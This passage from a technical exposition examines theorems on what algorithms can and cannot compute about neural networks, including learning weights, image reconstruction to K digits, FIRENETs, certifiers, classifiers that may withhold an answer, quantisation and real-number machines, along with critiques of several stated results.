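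Randomness gives only limited help. A randomised program can land near (1/2, 0) on some runs and near (0, 1/2) on others, but no single run can land near both. The two probabilities therefore add up to at most 1, so at least one of them is at most 1/2. The same figure appears in the theorems on randomised algorithms below.

As printed, the lemma makes the stronger claim that, for some problem, the algorithm fails whatever measurements it receives. This is false if someone who knows the answer may choose the measurements, because they can choose one that encodes the answer, which the algorithm can then copy. The proof uses the same measurements for both problems, and step 2 also requires the two sets of data to approach a common limit, as they do in the example. With these two conditions added, the argument is sound.

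### Recovering a network from its own outputs

Theorem 3.7 concerns a learner that receives n inputs and outputs of an unknown network and has to return its weights. The learner knows the architecture, which has at least two layers and at least three units in the first hidden layer. The activation function must be computable, limited in steepness and not affine. For every learning algorithm and every distance, however large, there is a network for which the algorithm returns weights further than that distance from those of every network with the same architecture and function.

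Three ReLU units are enough to show why. Let

g(x) = k · ReLU(x − ½) − 2k · ReLU(x − ½ − 1/k²) + k · ReLU(x − ½ − 2/k²).

This function rises with slope k to a height of 1/k, falls back to 0 and stays there, so it gets closer to the zero function as k grows. But a network with three hidden units has a slope of at most 3M², where M is the size of its largest weight, so M must be at least √(k/3) to reach slope k. With k = 30,000, the function's maximum height is only 1/30,000, yet some weight has to be at least 100 in size.

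When the learning algorithm runs on samples of the zero function, it settles its weights to within 1 after finitely many readings. If k is large enough, samples of the tooth at the same inputs also fit those readings, so the algorithm returns almost the same weights. The correct weights for the tooth grow without limit as k grows, so the error in the returned weights can be arbitrarily large.

(The paper's proof applies Lemma B.1 to two sequences of functions and, in a remark, takes the second to be zero. For ReLU networks, that choice violates the lemma's second condition. Multiplying the weights and biases of a tooth's hidden layer by a large number and dividing its output weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged. Setting the output weights, now tiny, to 0 then gives the zero function, so the two functions have networks with almost equal weights. The direct argument above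 avoids the problem.)

It follows that no algorithm can recover the exact input–output function of every network (Corollary 3.9), because the weights returned by such an algorithm would be a correct set. When the sample inputs are fixed in advance, proving this takes almost no computability theory, because a tooth that fits between two samples does not affect the data. The corollary also covers inputs chosen to suit the network. This stronger result holds for algorithms that accept all real numbers as data, because their outputs stay bounded when the data do, but it can fail for algorithms that only have to handle computable numbers.

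The distance in Theorem 3.7 is between weights. A network that outputs 0 everywhere has entirely the wrong weights for the tooth, but its worst-case error is only 1/k. Boche and colleagues point out that networks with very different weights can compute almost the same function, so an arbitrarily close approximation may still exist, and their theorem does not rule out an algorithm that finds it.

### Learning with a tolerance

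For any tolerance ε, Theorem 4.4 gives an algorithm that finds a network whose errors at the n samples are all below ε. The algorithm lists all networks of the architecture with rational weights, calculates each one's errors at the samples to within ε/4, and accepts the first network whose calculated errors are all below ε/2. (These constants differ slightly from the paper's.) The search always ends, because the samples came from a network of this architecture and rational weights can get arbitrarily close to its weights. The accepted network's true errors are always below ε, but which network is accepted may depend on the approximations the algorithm reads, so the search is not a computable function in the strict sense.

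Boche and colleagues acknowledge that the search is far too slow to use and that its guarantee covers only the sample points, where a program could look up the answers.

Theorem 4.5 extends the guarantee to a neighbourhood of each sample if the unknown network's weights have a known bound. Bounded weights limit the slope. If the target has a slope of at most S and the learned network a slope of at most T, the difference between them changes by at most r(S + T) over a distance r. Starting from an error below ε/2 at the sample, the error stays below ε within the radius

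r = ε / (2(S + T)),

which a program can calculate. The paper takes the slope limit to be proportional to the largest weight. In a network with L layers, it grows like the L-th power of that weight, which makes the radius smaller but still computable.

For networks with one input, three hidden units and weights up to 10, the slopes are at most 300. A tolerance of 0.1 gives a radius of about 0.00008, so 6,000 evenly spaced samples are enough to guarantee the error bound on all of [0, 1]. A grid with the same spacing in d dimensions would need 6,000^d samples. Boche and colleagues note that the conditions are necessary because a tooth could otherwise lie undetected between samples.

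### Minimising the training loss

Both positive results assume that some network of the given architecture reproduces the target exactly. If none does, a natural goal is to find the network with the lowest training loss, which measures error on the training data. Lee, Boche and Kutyniok proved in *Computability of Optimizers* (2023) that no perfect loss-minimising algorithm exists even for a particular small network with one hidden layer. They expect similar results for larger networks, because more parameters should make the task harder. Their theorem, too, concerns the weights, and they note that it does not rule out approximating the network's function. Boche and colleagues describe the theorem more strongly, as showing that no algorithm can get near the optimal loss on every dataset.

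*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2025) proves a result about an algorithm that only has to find an *approximate minimiser*, a network whose loss is within ε of the lowest possible, and report that network's outputs at the training points. The algorithm can read the training inputs to any precision, but never exactly. The result assumes that a loss of at most ε forces every output to within some η < 1/2 of its correct label, which is 0 or 1.

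Under these conditions, for any fixed ReLU architecture, any randomised algorithm and any probability p below 1/2, there are uncountably many training sets for which an approximate minimiser exists but the algorithm's reported outputs are off by at least 1/4 − 3η/4 (0.175 for η = 0.1) with probability greater than p. The training points are well separated and none is close to a boundary between labels, so the jump in the classifier does not cause the error. Nor do local minima, where training can get stuck, because the theorem also covers algorithms more powerful than any Turing machine.

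The number of training points that the theorem requires suggests a mechanism. Suppose the points lie on a line with labels that alternate between 0 and 1. Along a line, the output of a ReLU network consists of a limited number of straight pieces, and the required number of points is at least three times that limit. Some piece must therefore cover three points labelled, say, 0, 1 and 0, and it misses at least one of those labels by at least 1/2. If every point with label 1 is moved a tiny distance off the line, a steep enough network can use this shift to fit every point. The outputs of the best network thus depend on whether the shift is tiny or zero. A program with approximate inputs cannot always tell which, so even if it knows all the labels, it cannot always determine whether a network of the prescribed size can reproduce them.

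The paper's other main theorem is about stability. For certain classifiers and input distributions, a network of fixed size can label all the training and validation data correctly, but an arbitrarily small change to at most two input coordinates then produces errors of at least 1/2 at many of the data points. A network whose size depends on the data can be both accurate and stable. The instability comes from fixing the network's size, so a better training algorithm would not remove it.

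### Image reconstruction to K digits

Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022), in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, studied *inverse problems* such as magnetic resonance imaging, where the task is to recover an image x from measurements y = Ax + e. The matrix A describes the device and has fewer rows (m) than columns (N), and e is noise. They considered three standard ways to choose among the images that fit the measurements: basis pursuit, LASSO and square-root LASSO. The two-coefficient example above is a square-root LASSO problem with m = 1 and N = 2.

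The training data consist of approximations of A, a finite list of measurements, and solutions, all available to any precision. The solutions in the data do not reveal the correct solution, because each one belongs to an approximated problem. In the example, the data may include the coefficients (2, 2) with the solution (1/2, 0), although the exact second coefficient is slightly larger and the correct solution is near (0, 1/2).

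Their first theorem states that for every such problem, some network gives an exact solution at every measurement in the list. This is a weak statement, since the list is finite and some network passes through any finite set of points. Their second theorem is about finding such networks. For every K ≥ 3 and every L ≥ 1, there is a class of problems for which three things hold at once:

- **K digits.** No algorithm produces a network with an error of at most 10^−K for every problem in the class. For any p > 1/2, no randomised algorithm does so with a probability of at least p.
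- **K − 1 digits.** A deterministic algorithm achieves this, but no bound on the amount of training data is enough. For every randomised algorithm, every number M and every p with 0 ≤ p < (N − m)/(N − m + 1), some training set makes the probability of missing K − 1 digits or needing more than M training data greater than p.
- **K − 2 digits.** A deterministic algorithm achieves this with L training data, and L can be 1.

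The first clause leaves open a success rate of exactly 1/2, which guessing between two candidates would achieve. The limit in the second clause approaches 1 as more measurements are missing, and is 0.99 when N exceeds m by 99. "Training data" here includes ever more precise versions of the same measurements, so the data may fall short in precision rather than in the number of images. Each problem needs only a finite amount of data, but nobody can bound that amount in advance.

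Bastounis and colleagues call this pattern *generalised hardness of approximation*. A solution is easy to compute when the allowed error is above some threshold, but impossible or impractically slow to compute when it is below. In the two-coefficient example, the threshold is about 0.35. Always returning the midpoint (1/4, 1/4) gives about that error whichever candidate answer is correct, and no algorithm can guarantee a smaller error.

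The obstacle is a lack of information about the problem, so unlimited computing power would not help. The theorem of Colbrook and colleagues holds even for Blum–Shub–Smale machines, which store real numbers exactly, and for randomised machines that can solve the halting problem. It does not conflict with the positive result for basis pursuit on such machines, because the machines in the theorem receive only approximate inputs.

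They illustrated the theorem with an experiment on square-root LASSO, using 19 × 20 matrices and 8,000 training samples. The two types of network were LISTA, which is a trainable version of a classical iterative method, and FIRENET, which they designed.

| K | Accuracy ruled out | LISTA error | FIRENET error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.0026 |
| 6 | 0.000001 | 0.000003 | 0.0000015 |

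Improving the precision of the inputs from 2^−10 to 2^−30 barely changed the errors, which all lie between 10^−K and 10^−(K−1), as the theorem predicts. The experiment tested only two network types, on inputs from the classes built for the proof, so it illustrates the failure but cannot confirm a claim about all algorithms. It also shows that the barrier can be harmless, since few users would mind an error of three millionths.

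### FIRENETs

Colbrook and colleagues also found a condition on A under which an algorithm can construct an accurate network. They first explain how an accurate method can be unstable without such a condition. If two very different images produce almost the same measurements and a method reconstructs both accurately, then a tiny change in the measurements must turn one reconstruction into the other. This argument needs no computability theory, and it explains the instability of trained networks more directly than the theorem about K digits does.

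Their condition, the *robust null space property in levels*, rules out such pairs among images that are *sparse in levels*. These images have a limited number of nonzero coefficients at each scale when written in wavelets, which are building blocks ranging from coarse to fine. The condition requires the measurements of two such images to differ in proportion to the difference between the images. The two-coefficient example violates the condition when both coefficients are 2, since (1/2, 0) and (0, 1/2) each have one nonzero entry and give the same measurement.

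FIRENET stands for "fast iterative restarted network". The construction starts from an iterative method for the square-root LASSO problem, restarts it at intervals, and turns its steps into the layers of a network. The algorithm needs the matrix, the sparsity limits and a few constants, but no example images. If the image is within δ of a sparse one and the noise is at most δ, then a network with a number of layers proportional to n has an error of at most a constant times

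δ + e^−n.

The second term shrinks exponentially with depth, but the first remains, so the theorem does not guarantee K digits for every K. The theorem bounds the error relative to the true image, and noise already limits how accurately that image can be recovered. The proof works because, under the condition on A, any candidate with a nearly optimal objective value is close to the true image. In the two-coefficient example, by contrast, two candidates with nearly equal objective values can be 0.7 apart.

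The condition holds with high probability for a type of random sampling used in imaging, provided the number of measurements is at least proportional to the number of significant wavelet coefficients times a logarithmic factor.

To test stability, Colbrook and colleagues searched for the small perturbations that did the most damage. They began with AUTOMAP, a trained network for magnetic resonance imaging whose developers had promised "superior immunity to noise". The perturbations completely deformed its reconstruction of a brain image. FIRENET's reconstruction of the same image stayed stable under perturbations at least as large, even though the researchers tuned the search much more carefully for FIRENET. The combination was also stable when they gave AUTOMAP's output to a FIRENET as a starting guess. The researchers acknowledge that other tests might find instabilities, and they rely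 on the theorem for a guarantee against all perturbations.

A second experiment shows why stability is not enough. The researchers trained two U-nets, a common type of image network, on pictures of ellipses, one with noise and one without. They then added a small line of text to a test image. The U-net trained without noise reproduced the text but was unstable. The one trained with noise was stable but removed the text almost entirely, and in a medical scan the lost detail could be a tumour. FIRENET kept the text and was stable, but its guarantee covers only images that are nearly sparse in wavelets.

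### Interval networks

Users might tolerate errors if a second network estimated how uncertain the first one is. An *interval network* is meant to do this by giving a lower and an upper bound for each output. In the two-coefficient example, x₁ has a single correct value for each unequal pair of coefficients near 2, either close to 1/2 or equal to 0. A good interval network therefore exists for each such pair, because a constant network can put a narrow interval around that value.

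No algorithm can compute such a network from approximate data in every case. When both coefficients equal 2, the readings an algorithm has taken by the time it stops fit some problems where x₁ is close to 1/2 and others where x₁ is 0. If the interval contains both values, it is sound in the sense used for certifiers, but it is about 1/2 wide and greatly overstates the uncertainty for the unequal coefficient pairs that fit the same readings. If the interval omits one of the values, it excludes the correct value for some problem that fits those readings.

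Estimating the first network's error does not help. If that network outputs x₁ = 1/2, its error is either almost 0 or 1/2, so any single estimate is off by about 1/4 or more in one of the two cases. Colbrook and colleagues similarly note that, for problems with an accuracy threshold, it is typically impossible to check whether an algorithm has failed, so nobody could trust the answers of even an algorithm that succeeded half the time.

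### Are these worst cases relevant?

Each of these impossibility proofs shows that every algorithm fails on some problem in a class, which the proof usually constructs. In the theorem on K digits, the class depends on K and L. A critic can reasonably ask whether any problem from a real scanner or dataset belongs to such a class.

In the slides *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks*, Colbrook replies that the three minimisation problems are well understood and widely used, and that he and his colleagues chose them to avoid "bizarre, unnatural & pathological mappings". The problems in the class are also well-conditioned by the usual measures, so poor conditioning, the standard explanation for numerical trouble, cannot be the cause. These points answer the objection that the minimisation methods are exotic, but they do not show that the matrices in the class resemble those of real devices.

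The journal version adds a reply, missing from the preprint *Can Stable and Accurate Neural Networks Be Computed?* (2021), to the common assumption that training data follow a probability distribution. Colbrook and colleagues argue that no computable distribution would make the K-digit task solvable, because sampling from one would amount to a randomised algorithm, which their theorem already covers. This is convincing if the randomness lies in the approximations of a fixed problem, but not if the problem itself is random. Suppose that the two coefficients in the example are independent and uniform between 2 and 3, and that a program reads each to within 0.001. If it picks the coefficient with the larger reading, it can be wrong only when the true values differ by at most 0.002, which happens in about 0.4% of cases. More precise readings reduce this share.

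Bastounis and colleagues stress that their theorems cover uncountably many classifiers and training sets. They contrast their stability theorem with the classical No-Free-Lunch theorem, which gives one bad classifier and one bad distribution for each learning algorithm. But an uncountable set can have probability zero. For example, uncountably many pairs satisfy a₁ = a₂, yet a random pair almost never does.

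Boche and colleagues limit their claim, writing that non-computability "should not be understood as undermining the power of deep learning". Colbrook and colleagues want a classification of the conditions under which algorithms can compute stable and accurate networks, and offer FIRENETs as a first step. For classifiers, Bastounis and colleagues leave open whether the stable networks of variable size are approximate minimisers of some optimisation problem that accounts for perturbations, and whether an algorithm could solve that problem efficiently.

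## Proofs of what can be guaranteed under added conditions

Most of the impossibility proofs above no longer apply once the user gives something up, such as a sharp tolerance or an answer for every input. An algorithm can then give a proven guarantee. The requirements vary widely and often include knowledge about the target, which someone must supply in advance.

### Tolerant tests

Suppose that programs exist for both the target f and the approximator g. The error |f(x) − g(x)| is then computable too, but an exact exit flag still fails at inputs where the error equals the tolerance ε. A tolerant flag makes one of two reports, "below 2ε" or "above ε", and its report is always true:

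1. Compute the error to within ε/4 and call the result r.
2. If r is below 1.5ε, the true error is below 1.75ε, so report "below 2ε".
3. Otherwise the true error is at least 1.25ε, so report "above ε".

The comparison always ends because r and 1.5ε are rational numbers. If the error lies between 1.25ε and 1.75ε, the report can depend on which approximations of x the program reads, but either report is true. The flag is therefore not strictly a function of x, and the theorem on exact exit flags does not apply to it.

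As an example, let the target be f(x) = x² on [0, 1] and the network

g(x) = 0.5 · ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 0.5).

The two agree at 0, 1/2 and 1, and the error is largest at 1/4 and 3/4, where it is 0.0625. With ε = 0.04, the computed error at x = 1/4 can be anything from 0.0525 to 0.0725, and the flag may report either "below 0.08" or "above 0.04". At x = 0.02, where the error is 0.0096, the flag always reports "below 0.08".

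The same idea can certify a whole network. In the example, the error changes by at most 0.5 per unit of x. Every input lies within 0.02 of one of 26 evenly spaced grid points, so the error at that input differs by at most 0.01 from the error at the grid point. The largest error at the grid points is 0.0624, so the worst-case error is between 0.0624 and 0.0724. A certifier that compares the largest grid-point error with 1.5ε accepts the network for ε = 0.05 and rejects it for ε = 0.04. With a grid this fine relative to ε, the certifier accepts every network whose worst-case error is at most ε (completeness) and rejects every network whose worst-case error is 2ε or more (soundness).

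A tolerant flag requires a program that computes the target. Someone who has that program could run it instead of the network, so the flag saves no time during use. It is useful when the program is too slow for daily work, such as a simulation that takes hours, and the checking is done in advance. If the target is not computable, no program exists to compare the network with.

### Classifiers that may give no answer

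Slack of this kind does not help with class labels, because there are no values between them. In *A Computability Perspective on (Verified) Machine Learning*, Crook, Morgan and colleagues let the program withhold its answer by adding a value ⊥ to the labels, meaning "no information". A program whose value at x is ⊥ never stops on x, so a user waiting for an answer cannot tell ⊥ from a slow computation.

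The step function becomes computable if its value at 1/2 is ⊥ (no answer). The program reads increasingly accurate approximations of x until they show whether x is above or below 1/2. Similarly, a support-vector machine gives no answer on its separating hyperplane. A neural network gives a label if that label's score exceeds some threshold of at least 0.5, and no answer otherwise. Crook and colleagues add that ⊥ is useful even in floating-point arithmetic, where programs can test equality, because a program that tracks its rounding errors can withhold an answer when they grow too large.

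One question a program might answer about such a classifier is whether it gives the label n to every point of a region A. The program must confirm this if it is true but may run forever if it is false. The proof uses the fact that a classifier labels x after reading finitely many approximations, so it gives the same label to every input close enough to x. If all of A has the label n, each point of A lies in a small ball of inputs with that label. If A is also *compact*, which in ordinary space means closed and bounded, finitely many of these balls cover it, and a program can search for them.

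For the step function and the region [0.6, 0.9], one ball from 0.55 to 0.95 is enough. If the region is not compact, a finite cover may not exist. For example, every number in (1/2, 1] has the label 1, but each ball must lie a positive distance from 1/2, so no finite collection covers the interval.

The opposite question, whether some point of A gets the label n, is easier. The program needs a list of points of A that come arbitrarily close to every point of A (called *overt* access), and it tries them one after another. If any point of A has the label n, so do all points near it, and one of them is on the list.

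A program that runs both searches side by side has three possible outcomes. Crook and colleagues give the example of an automated trading system that can buy, sell or do nothing (⊥). For a region of very favourable market indicators, the verdict is 1 if the system always buys and 0 if it sells anywhere in the region. The program gives no verdict if the system sometimes does nothing but never sells.

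The two searches also extend the tolerant certifier to targets without a known limit on their slope. One search tries to prove that the error is below 2ε everywhere on a closed box, the other looks for a point where the error is above ε, and at least one of them must succeed.

### Testing for constancy

The test *locallyConstant* applies these searches to the inputs within a given distance of a point x. It returns 1 if all of them have the same label and 0 if two of them have different labels. It gives no answer if some inputs have no label and the rest agree. For the step function at x = 0.6, all three outcomes occur:

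| Distance | Inputs tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.55 to 0.65 | 1, because all have the label 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 to 0.7 | No answer, because 0.5 has no label and the rest have the label 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0, because both labels occur |

(The paper words the outcome 0 in two ways. Its theorem asks for two inputs with different labels, as above, while its definition asks for an input whose label differs from that of x. The versions disagree only when x itself has no label, and a program can compute either one.)

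A related program computes the distance from x to the nearest input with a different label, if the unlabelled inputs do not fill a whole shell around x. For the step function at x = 0.6, it computes the distance, 0.1, to any desired precision, even though the yes-or-no test never returns a result at exactly that distance.

Crook and colleagues suggest running locallyConstant in a self-driving car to check whether the classifier can be trusted on the current input. This is too optimistic, because the test only shows that the label is constant near that input, not that it is correct. Suppose training has put the threshold at 0.45 when the true one is 0.5. At x = 0.47, with a distance of 0.01, the test returns 1 even though the classifier mislabels every input from 0.46 to 0.48. A classifier that gives all inputs the same label passes everywhere. The test also returns 0 for an entirely correct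 classifier near the true threshold, where the label should change.

The outcome 0 does reveal an error if the true label is known to be constant over the tested distance. Crook and colleagues give the example of an elephant photograph, which cannot become a car photograph through changes to a few pixels. If the classifier's label changes, at least one of the two labels is wrong. With the same knowledge, the outcome 1 proves correctness if one input in the tested region has a label that is known to be right. Both facts about the target must come from outside the test.

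They apply the method to training as well. A learner takes labelled examples and returns a classifier. One test determines whether adding a single example could change the label of x. Another allows up to N extra examples, all at least a given distance from x. They call the training data *dense* at x if no such addition can change the label, and *sparse* if some addition can. A program can compute both tests, in the sense that allows it to give no answer, if the space of inputs is compact and overt. The tests determine whether the data settle the label this learner gives x, but that label may be wrong.

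This framework does not limit how often a classifier can fail to answer. A program that never stops on any input is a valid classifier. In the halting example, so is a program that outputs 1 when the machine corresponding to the input halts and otherwise runs forever. For the step function, the classifier fails to answer only at a single point, but how many inputs go unanswered depends on the target function.

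Boche and colleagues explain that this positive result does not contradict their negative one because Crook and colleagues assume a computable classifier and ask what a program can verify about it. The negative result concerns whether any computable classifier agrees with the target on every input.

Many networks can be verified without ⊥. If the units are piecewise linear, like ReLUs, and the weights are known fractions, then any question that uses only addition, multiplication, comparison and the words "for all" and "there exists" has an algorithm that always answers yes or no. This follows from the logician Alfred Tarski's method for removing "for all" and "there exists" from such statements step by step. One such question is whether the ramp exceeds 0.9 anywhere between 0.49 and 0.5.

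Crook and colleagues note two drawbacks besides the infeasible running time. Asking a question about measured data requires describing the data exactly in the same language, and extending the method to sigmoidal units seems to depend on Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement about the exponential function.

### A gap between the classes

A classifier can label every input correctly if no input comes near a boundary. Boche and colleagues observe that the classes must be separated to some degree, as in their example with (0, 1) and (2, 3), but they state this only as a necessary condition. If the domain is bounded, any positive distance δ between the classes is sufficient:

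1. Lay a grid over the domain, fine enough that every point is within δ/8 of a grid point.
2. Inputs less than δ/2 from the same grid point are less than δ apart, so they share a label. Enter that label in a table next to the grid point.
3. To classify x, read it to within δ/4, find the grid point nearest to the reading, and look up its label. This grid point is at most 3δ/8 from x, so the label is right.

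For inputs between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.1, the table has 41 entries, but the number grows exponentially with the number of input coordinates. When there is a gap between the classes, the labels also extend to a continuous function on a surrounding box, so by the universal approximation theorem some network stays within 0.1 of the right label on every input. A program can approximate the network's output to within another 0.1 and round it to get the right label. The network's outputs for different labels differ by at least 0.8, so if two classes are exactly δ apart, its slope must reach at least 0.8/δ, a bound that rises as the gap narrows.

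The argument fails if the domain is unbounded. Suppose the inputs are the intervals [0, 1], [2, 3], [4, 5] and so on, and the label on the nth interval is 1 if the nth Turing machine halts and 0 otherwise. The classes are at least 1 apart, but the table would be infinite, and no program can compute its entries.

Someone also has to guarantee that no input falls into the gap. As the section on exact emulation explained, a program cannot recognise exactly the inputs that belong to no class, but it can do so approximately. In the example with (0, 1) and (2, 3), a program can test at the same time whether x is below 1.2, between 1.1 and 1.9, or above 1.8, and respond to whichever it confirms first. Every member of a class then gets its correct label, and every input from 1.2 to 1.8 gets the answer "neither". Inputs between 1.1 and 1.2 or between 1.8 and 1.9 can get either "neither" or the label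 of the nearer class. No such test can be built for photographs, because nobody can describe the classes precisely enough to say where the gap is.

### Quantised inputs and weights

Numbers with a fixed number of decimal places have gaps between them, and multiplying them by a power of ten turns them into integers. Boche and colleagues therefore study quantisation using integer inputs and weights, which a program can store exactly and test for equality.

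Theorem 4.8 is the counterpart of the paper's theorem that no algorithm can recover every real-valued network from samples. For any fixed architecture with integer weights, one algorithm can recover every network's function on all integer inputs, given a dataset chosen for that network. This guarantee is weaker than it seems, because the dataset's first input is an integer code for the network's own weights, which the algorithm decodes.

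For example, such a code could turn a network's weights 3, −1 and 2 into a single number. If we number the integers 0, 1, −1, 2, −2, 3 and so on, starting from 0, the three weights become 5, 2 and 3. Using these as the exponents of the first three primes gives 2⁵ · 3² · 5³ = 36,000. Anyone who receives 36,000 as an input can factor it to recover the weights. Only someone who already knows the network can prepare this dataset, so the theorem is of no use for learning an unknown target.

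Theorem 4.9 covers any dataset that comes from an integer network. The algorithm tries every integer network with the given architecture in turn and returns the first one that matches every sample exactly. The search ends because the original network is among those it tries, but if one label is wrong and no network fits, it can run forever. As with the tolerant version for real weights, the guarantee covers only the sample points, and two networks that agree there can differ greatly elsewhere. If there are only finitely many inputs, the dataset can include them all. The guarantee then covers every input, but the dataset already contains every output, so there is nothing left to learn.

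Proposition 4.11 states that every classifier on a bounded set of integer inputs is computable. The proof is that such a set is finite, so a program can contain a table of all the inputs and their labels.

An obvious objection is the size of the table, which has 256^784 entries, or about 10^1888, for greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels with 256 levels. (A later section covers the computing resources that finite problems require.) A more basic objection is that the proposition gives no method for obtaining the table. For example, a classifier that labels each of the first million Turing machines on a list by whether it halts is computable, because one of the 2^1,000,000 possible tables is correct. But no algorithm can produce the correct table for every length of list, since it would solve the halting problem. A long enough list also includes a machine that searches for a contradiction in the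 usual axioms of mathematics. If the axioms are consistent, this machine runs forever, but we cannot prove that from the axioms.

So the proposition shows that a perfect classifier exists, but it doesn't show that anyone can find or recognise it. For photographs, people would have to create the table by labelling the images.

Most targets are not quantised, so rounding their inputs may change the problem. Let f̂(x) be the value of f at the whole number nearest to x. By Proposition 4.12, if f is not computable, then for small enough ε no program can correctly decide for every input x whether f̂(x) is within ε of f(x).

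As stated, this is false. If f is the function that rounds to the nearest whole number, with halves going down, it is not computable, because it jumps. But f̂ equals f everywhere, so a flag that always outputs 1 is correct. The flag is uncomputable exactly when f̂ differs from f by ε or more somewhere. In that case a correct flag must take both values, because f̂ and f always agree at whole numbers, and no computable flag on a line can take both. This holds whether or not f is computable. The exact flag is uncomputable even for f(x) = x with ε = 0.1, although a tolerant flag solves the problem there.

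The proposition's warning still holds that, in general, no algorithm can tell where a quantised problem is faithful to the original. A different target shows this. For each machine n that halts, let f rise from 0 at n to 1 at n + 1/4 and fall back to 0 at n + 1/2. Let f be 0 everywhere else. The rounded version of f is 0 everywhere, because f is 0 at every whole number. The rounding error at n + 1/4 is therefore 1 if machine n halts and 0 otherwise, so computing even a tolerant flag with ε below 1/2 would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

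A fact about f, established beforehand, can provide the guarantee in place of the algorithm. If f has a slope of at most 2, then rounding the input to the nearest multiple of 0.01 changes the value by at most 0.01. For the step function, the same rounding gives wrong labels only for inputs from 0.495 up to 0.5, which round up to the threshold.

### Checking answers one by one

Some problems have answers that are easy to check, even for someone who could not have found them. Suppose a network claims that 18 is the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, and supplies the equation

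18 = 4 · 252 − 5 · 198.

A few lines of code can confirm that 18 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any common divisor of 252 and 198 must divide the right-hand side, and therefore 18, so none can be larger. These checks prove that the answer is correct without any information about the network.

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed a general theory of such checks in 1989 under the name *program checking*. Their checker receives a program P and an input x, and it may also run P on other inputs. With high probability, it must accept if P is correct on all inputs and reject if P is wrong on x. If P is right on x but wrong elsewhere, the checker may do either.

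Their best-known example concerns graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. Suppose P reports that two graphs G and H are different, meaning that no renaming of the points turns one into the other. The checker tosses a coin to choose G or H, shuffles the names of its points, and asks P whether the result matches G. If the graphs are different, a correct P always identifies the chosen graph. If they are the same, the shuffled graph gives no information about the coin toss, so P has only a one-half chance of answering correctly, whatever it does. The probability that a wrong report passes 20 rounds is about one in a million.

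Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum applied this idea to trained networks in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024). They train a model to give an answer and then prove to a fixed verification algorithm that the answer is correct. One of their tasks is computing the greatest common divisor. The verifier's soundness, meaning its protection against wrong answers, is a worst-case guarantee that holds for every input and every model, while the model's success in producing proofs that the verifier accepts holds only on average over a distribution of inputs.

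In 2026, AI systems wrote machine-checked proofs of famous conjectures and of certain security properties of software. These proofs are written in formal languages that let a computer check every step, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote them. People do have to trust the checking program and make sure that the formal statement matches what they meant. For example, a proof that a program never makes a memory error does not show that its results are right.

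The check certifies only one output, and the network may still fail on the next input. Used as an exit flag, such a checker never accepts a wrong answer (or almost never, if it uses randomness), but it raises a false alarm whenever the network gives a correct answer without an adequate proof.

A check can also certify that an approximate answer has a nearly minimal value without showing that the answer is close to the true minimiser. In the two-coefficient problem of the previous section, no pair can bring the quantity to be minimised below 1/M, where M is the larger coefficient, as long as M is at least 1. With coefficients 2 and 2.001, that limit is about 0.49975. The pair (1/2, 0) gives 0.5, so a checker can certify that its value is within 0.00025 of the minimum, even though the pair is about 0.71 away from the true minimiser, (0, 0.49975). The certificate is enough for a user who wants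 a low value, but it doesn't help a user find out which of the two unknown numbers is zero.

### Machines that store real numbers exactly

Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2025), in *Inverse problems are solvable on real number signal processing hardware*, keep the strict demands but switch to the Blum–Shub–Smale machine, an idealised computer that adds, multiplies and compares real numbers exactly. This machine computes the step function with one comparison. When the coefficients are near 2, it also solves the two-coefficient problem with one comparison, outputting (1/a₁, 0) if a₁ is at least a₂ and (0, 1/a₂) otherwise.

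They prove that such a machine can evaluate any network whose activation function it can compute, which includes ReLU networks (Theorem 3.1). They also prove that a single program can solve basis pursuit for every real measurement matrix of a given size, every measurement and every noise level for which a solution exists (Theorem 4.3), and that the same holds for LASSO (Theorem 4.5). The proof for basis pursuit translates the problem into polynomials:

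1. The condition that the image x fits the measurements y to within the noise level is ‖Ax − y‖² ≤ ε². This is a polynomial inequality in the entries of x.
2. The quantity to minimise, the sum of the |xᵢ|, is not a polynomial. Writing each xᵢ as wᵢ − zᵢ, with both parts at least 0, turns it into the sum of all wᵢ + zᵢ, which is one.
3. Tarski's method yields an algorithm that minimises a polynomial under polynomial conditions, using only exact arithmetic and comparisons.

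The number of operations grows exponentially with the number of unknowns, so the algorithm proves that the computation is possible but is not practical. The machine also cannot compute square roots exactly, although a Turing machine can approximate them to any precision. This limit affects magnetic resonance imaging, which uses complex numbers, because the size of a complex number involves a square root. For complex images, Boche and colleagues therefore change the quantity to minimise, either by adding up the sizes of the real and imaginary parts or by using a polynomial approximation. For the polynomial approximation, they have no bound on the distance between the new solution and the original one.

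Much of the advantage comes from exact inputs. If the matrix, the measurements and the noise level are known fractions, Tarski's method also runs on an ordinary computer, which can then approximate a correct solution to any precision. In the two-coefficient problem, this means comparing two fractions. Approximate inputs remove the advantage, as *Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware* stresses. Boche and colleagues reply that approximate inputs waste the machine's main strength, which is true, but a scanner's measurements are approximate whatever machine processes them.

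Nobody has built such a machine, and researchers disagree about whether anyone could. In the preprint of their paper on classification, Boche and colleagues suggested that hardware beyond purely digital computation might be a solution. The 2025 paper on inverse problems cites computing with living cells and progress on neuromorphic chips, which imitate biological neurons and compute partly with continuous voltages and currents. It reports a conjecture that the Blum–Shub–Smale machine describes such systems in abstract form, but adds that the machine is not a suitable model of current analogue hardware. In their paper on transparency, Boche and colleagues write that the main advantage of neuromorphic systems at present is the energy they are expected to save.

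The main objection is that the extra power depends on infinite precision. *Beyond Bits* (2026), an introduction to computation with real numbers, describes how a program could "cheat" by packing an enormous amount of information into a single real number. The number c from the section on exact emulation, whose digits encode the halting problem, is an extreme case. To solve the halting problem by multiplying by 10 and reading off digits, a machine would first have to be given c.

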